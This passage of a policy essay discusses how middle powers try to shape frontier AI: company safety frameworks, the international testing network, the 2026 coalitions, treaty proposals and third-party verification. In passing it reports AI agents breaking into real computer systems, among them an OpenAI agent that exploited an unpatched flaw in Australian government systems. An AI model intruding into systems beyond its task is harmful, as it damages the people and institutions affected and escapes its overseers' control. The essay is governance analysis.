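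The commitments don't stop a company from loosening its framework. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might relax some requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. This makes a company's limits depend on its least careful competitor, which a common promise was meant to prevent. There is still a reasonable argument for the change, because one company's restraint does less good if another releases the same capability.

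Governments also have no penalty for companies that break the promises. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety documentation only weeks later. Sixty British politicians accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments, but there was little more anyone could do. The commitments therefore had some influence at level 3 (how companies build and test models everywhere), mainly on companies that were willing to write a framework but had not yet done so.

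### A network of testers

At the Seoul summit, governments also planned a network of their testing institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. China is not among its ten members, which are Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

The members have run several joint exercises, mostly to find out whether different teams get the same result from the same test. The first used Meta's Llama 3.1 and showed that small differences in how testers set up a model could change its score. This matters because if Japan and Canada get different answers about whether a model is dangerous, its developer can choose the answer it prefers.

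In the second exercise, members tested two open-weight models in ten languages and found that safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. Middle powers are well suited to this work because Kenya's testers, for example, could check answers in Swahili that a team in San Francisco might misjudge. A third exercise in 2025 covered AI agents, including whether they leaked private information, helped with fraud or could carry out cyberattacks.

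In December 2025 the members changed the network's name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The new name describes scientists improving their methods and no longer suggests that the members might become regulators. Dropping "safety" probably made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in the network, since it had already removed the word from its own institute's name.

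American membership matters because most frontier models are American and closed. The network can test open-weight models without permission, as it did in its first two exercises. To test an unreleased model from OpenAI or Anthropic, it needs the company's consent and, since the White House's request about British testers in September, probably the US government's tolerance too. If the United States left, the other nine members could still agree on methods and examine Chinese open models, but they would learn much less about frontier models.

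### The coalitions of 2026

At Davos in January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called the state of the international order "a rupture, not a transition" and urged middle powers to coordinate against economic coercion, according to the University of Bath's *The UK and Canada*. He wanted countries with enough in common to form coalitions on particular issues rather than one permanent bloc, as Hague (2026), a former British foreign secretary, notes.

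On AI, Carney aims to avoid a choice between great powers and the largest cloud companies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* describes Canada's approach as building its own computing capacity, passing laws against specific harms, and forming coalitions. It also shows how uneven the contest is, with Meta committing C$13 billion to a single data centre in Alberta and the Canadian government committing C$2 billion.

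Britain began its own effort in April. Technology Secretary Liz Kendall said Britain would work on AI security with France, Germany and Canada, but insisted this would not weaken its relationship with the United States (Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026)). Most of the activity came in the autumn, after AI agents broke into several real computer systems.

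| Date in 2026 | Initiative | Money or enforceable duties |
|---|---|---|
| 21 September | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, signed by leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission | None |
| 13 October | Renewed AI security partnership between Canada and Britain | None announced |
| Early November | Canadian minister's talks in Berlin | No new funding or deadlines |
| 9 November | Paris Call, signed by governments and several developers | Voluntary promises |

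The September appeal is the most ambitious of these. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of Finland, asks companies for mandatory testing before release and for independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. It also asks governments to share reports of serious incidents. Australia, Canada, Germany, Singapore, Kenya, the Netherlands and the UAE signed. Developers need Dutch chipmaking machines and Emirati money, but neither government made access to them conditional on meeting the appeal's requests.

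The original list does not include the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan or South Korea. Later that month, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN that Britain would act as an "honest broker" and use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek one set of global standards. Hours earlier, President Trump had told the same meeting that he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence", according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thinks the G20 presidency gives Britain a chance to lead, but only if it wins the support of the United States and China.

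The agreement between Canada and Britain is more practical. According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026), the two countries will share information about frontier risks, partly through Five Eyes intelligence channels, and work on common standards, but will only "explore" staff exchanges and coordinated tests. The Berlin talks in November were similar, and EconoTimes' *Solomon’s Berlin Meetings Put Canada-Germany AI Cooperation in Focus* (2026) found no new funding terms or deadlines in them.

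The Paris Call came closest to winning a concession from developers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed it and promised mechanisms for shutting models down, but the French safety group CeSIA said it lacked effective enforcement (Stanciuc 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Signatories also pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents (Teige 2026, *Finland's AI Safety Push*).

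All four companies had already signed the EU's Code of Practice, which covers testing and incident reports, so the Paris Call's main addition may be the promise about shutdown mechanisms. It's too early to know whether the call has led any of them to change a product or procedure. A fair test will come the next time an AI agent breaks into a system in another country. If the developer tells that country's government within days, the Paris Call may have helped, though the developer might also be following European, Californian or new American reporting rules.

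### From an appeal to a treaty

The September signatories also asked UN members to explore a new international institution that would set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when models crossed capability thresholds. If a developer's model became able to run its own research programme, for example, the institution might send inspectors to confirm the result and then call a meeting. The appeal doesn't say what the states could decide at that meeting or what would happen to a country that ignored them.

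Conjecture and ControlAI, two AI safety campaign groups, have proposed a much more forceful treaty. Leicht, who opposes the plan, calls it an "admirably honest" account of what it would take for middle powers to stop a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He says the plan would have them threaten to sabotage critical digital infrastructure in the United States, which most of them have long treated as an ally.

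For a treaty like this to work, several things would have to happen in order:

1. A group of middle powers agrees on a limit, such as a maximum size for training runs, and accepts it at home.
2. The members find a way to tell whether a developer in another country has crossed it.
3. They threaten a cost large enough to matter and stay united while the United States responds.
4. The United States decides that accepting the limit is better than bearing the cost.
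5. China accepts the same limit, because the United States would otherwise have a strong reason to abandon it.

The fourth step depends on a generous assumption about how Washington would react, since an American president might treat sabotage, or even a serious threat of it, as an attack and respond with sanctions or force. Leicht also points out that the plan has no off-ramps and strongly rewards defection, so Washington could split the group with offers to individual members, as it could with a joint frontier project.

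Trade restrictions would be a less dangerous way to apply pressure, but they encourage the target to find other suppliers. In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, Liu (2026) recounts that South Korea built up its own producers after Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to it in 2019. Liu prefers small groups that make things together, such as optical parts for AI chips, which involve French, Israeli, American and Swedish companies. Members would have a reason to stay because each would depend on the others, but this approach is designed to share power in the supply chain and would not by itself limit what a developer trains.

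A treaty may also take too long to negotiate. Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at UK AISI, warned in October that superintelligent AI could emerge within 12 months. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took about three years to negotiate, even though both superpowers favoured it. If Irving is even roughly right, governments starting now would need a much faster process to finish in time.

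### Leicht's objection

Leicht thinks middle powers should stop trying to influence frontier development. He argues that the UN has no power over an issue when a great power objects, that no American government will let foreigners dictate its AI policy, and that refusing them is an easy way for an American politician to win votes. His main example is an appeal for AI "red lines" presented at the UN in 2025, which he suspects most powerful decision-makers had never heard of.

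He also thinks the attempts do harm. Americans who want safety rules at home have to answer the charge of importing European ideas. Governments that use their limited influence to promote global safety have less left for their own interests. And European governments, he says, now have to fear outright retaliation when they regulate American companies.

Since June, cutting off access to models has been an obvious way for Washington to retaliate, though Leicht does not specifically say it would do so. A middle power could lose a model its hospitals use because it asked for a safety rule it had little chance of getting. There is no public evidence that this has happened to any country that signed the September appeal, but that may only mean Washington doesn't consider the appeal worth punishing.

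Leicht's alternative is for middle powers to prepare for whatever the developers build, for example by strengthening their defences against criminals who use AI. Stronger defences would have helped Australia in June, because OpenAI's agent could not have used a flaw that Services Australia had already fixed. But defence has limits against a new model that nobody outside the company has seen, and Australia had no say over the research run that reached its systems. Countries exposed to this kind of risk have a national interest in how developers test their models, so asking for better controls is not purely altruistic, although Leicht tends to present it that way.

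Middle powers may also benefit from making plans before anyone will accept them. In a March report, Chatham House (2026) agrees with much of Leicht's diagnosis and describes coordination as close to impossible at present. It advises preparing for a crisis caused by AI and working out in advance how to use the aftermath. After a serious accident, the great powers may be willing to agree to something for only a few weeks. A tested reporting system and a draft agreement would be very useful then, even if Washington had ignored both for years.

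This is a good argument for drafting rules, running joint exercises and keeping channels open, which need few resources and are unlikely to provoke anyone. It is a much weaker argument for the Conjecture and ControlAI plan, because threats against the United States could destroy the trust that a coalition would need in a crisis. The autumn's one clear diplomatic success also fits Leicht's view fairly well. Britain regained early access to American models after its minister lobbied Washington privately on a narrow point, not after a public appeal.

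Even Leicht thinks middle powers might one day affect frontier development if they become stronger by pursuing their own interests.

### Verifiers between rivals

Middle powers might have more success offering the great powers a service than threatening them. If the United States and China agreed to limit their models, each would worry that the other was cheating, and neither would want the other's inspectors in its data centres. A third country could inspect both and report whether they had kept to the limit without revealing how the models worked.

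Ha-Chi Tran of the London School of Economics develops a version of this idea in *Brokerage in the Black Box*. Even developers can't fully explain why a large model gives a particular answer, so reading its code would not settle whether it is safe. Tran compares AI models with medicines, which regulators approve after trials and then monitor, without always fully understanding how they work. Tran suggests that countries such as South Korea, Singapore and India, which have technical skill and ties to both great powers, could run similar checks on AI.

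The difficulty is finding a country that both sides would trust. Britain has the best testers, but it shares intelligence with the United States and recently helped CAISI assess a Chinese model, so Beijing would have good reason to doubt its neutrality. Singapore is more plausible as a neutral party but has had less access to unreleased models. A joint team led by Singapore, with British or Korean specialists doing some of the tests, might solve this. Washington would still have to let foreigners examine its most valuable models, and in September it was reluctant to let even the British go first.

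Verification also requires an agreement, and the great powers do not have one. The closest thing to a negotiation about limits is between companies. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and revise them over time. They suggested measuring this by how well a model predicts text, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December with his company's own figures and an offer to collaborate, but warned that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game.

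This exchange concerns level 4, what developers build and how fast, more directly than anything the summits have produced. Everyone named in it works for one of two American companies, and no middle power took part. If the companies agree on a limit, each will need a way to check the other's figures. The British institute or the wider network could offer to do the checking, but both companies and the US government would have to want that.
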